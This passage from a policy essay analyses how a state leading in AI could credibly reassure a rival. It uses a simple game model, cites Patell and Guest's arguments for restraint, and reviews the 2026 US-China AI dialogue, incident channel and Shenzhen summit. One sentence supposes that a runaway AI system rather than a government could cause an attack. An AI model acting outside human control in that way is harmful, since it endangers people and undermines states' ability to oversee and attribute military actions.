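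Both proposals mainly protect the United States, which currently leads, so the target would need a programme of its own. A leader that hardened its data centres would also take away the target's chance to sabotage them, which could push a frightened target to act sooner. Resilience on only one side may therefore do little to reassure the other. The leader could help by leaving the target's submarines and missile command systems alone, which is a smaller sacrifice than giving up AI.

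Sharing the benefits of AI has a smaller effect in the game. If the target also gained benefits worth 20 from peace, such as medicines or access to the leader's models, it would tolerate a 33% chance of a broken promise. But the leader could later cut off any benefits it delivered over time, and benefits delivered in full at the start would give the target no further reason to keep the peace.

### Does reassurance waste the lead?

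Patell and Guest argue that a government that has spent heavily to get ahead would still serve its own interest by restricting itself, because even a war it won would be extremely costly. They point out that during the Cold War the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than for the ability to win a nuclear war.

In the game, a restrained leader gives up nothing it wanted by promising not to trample the target. An aggressive leader that keeps the option to trample gains 50 if the target stays passive and loses 20 if the target attacks, so it prefers the gamble unless an attack is more than about 71% likely. If it would instead lose 1,000 because the war might turn nuclear, a 5% chance of attack is enough to make the promise worthwhile.

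The objection is stronger against a leader that wants to coerce, because it can't enforce a 60-day deadline with weapons that are locked away. Patell and Guest's restraint covers only threats to a rival's survival, so the leader could keep the means to disable a data centre. But it would have difficulty convincing the target that the same tools couldn't disable its nuclear command system.

Reassurance can also backfire. Patell and Guest warn that new rules for secret AI weapons might alert rivals that such weapons are coming, and that a state able to bind itself could face pressure to make unreasonable promises.

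### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

On 25 September 2026, after Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the White House announced a dialogue with China on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which differ mainly in what they call the dialogue. Washington calls it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred term, and Beijing calls it the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. Both governments promised a further exchange by the end of November.

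Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026).

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for AI to remain under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). The next day Bessent said the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Trump announced "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details (WGCU, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026). News coverage of the summit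 does not mention a separate session of the Dialogue.

None of this would bind a state that was far ahead. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the understanding on military decisions. The Chinese account of the meeting mentions human control but no limits on military systems, according to the Czech article *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* on Centrum.cz. Joe Biden and Xi reached a narrower understanding about nuclear weapons in November 2024, according to the same article. Even a fully enforced rule would not address the target's main fear, because a president who personally ordered a disarming strike would be obeying the rule.

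The incident channel is more useful. One side could use it to explain that a runaway AI system, not a government, had caused an attack, or the other could use it to ask whether a failed training run was sabotage. That reduces the danger of misunderstanding but not the commitment problem.

Events around the summit also illustrate the difficulties that Pauly, Patell and Guest describe. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, which could widen the lead China is supposed to feel safe about. Trump told Xi that the two countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Because that assurance depends on both leaders staying in office, it would do little to reassure a Chinese official worried about a change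 of government.

On 1 December Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's top policy official, said the United States was not "pursuing the strangulation of China" but did insist on a favourable balance of power in the region (The Korea Times, *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says*, 2026). The September announcements put no limit on how favourable that balance could become.
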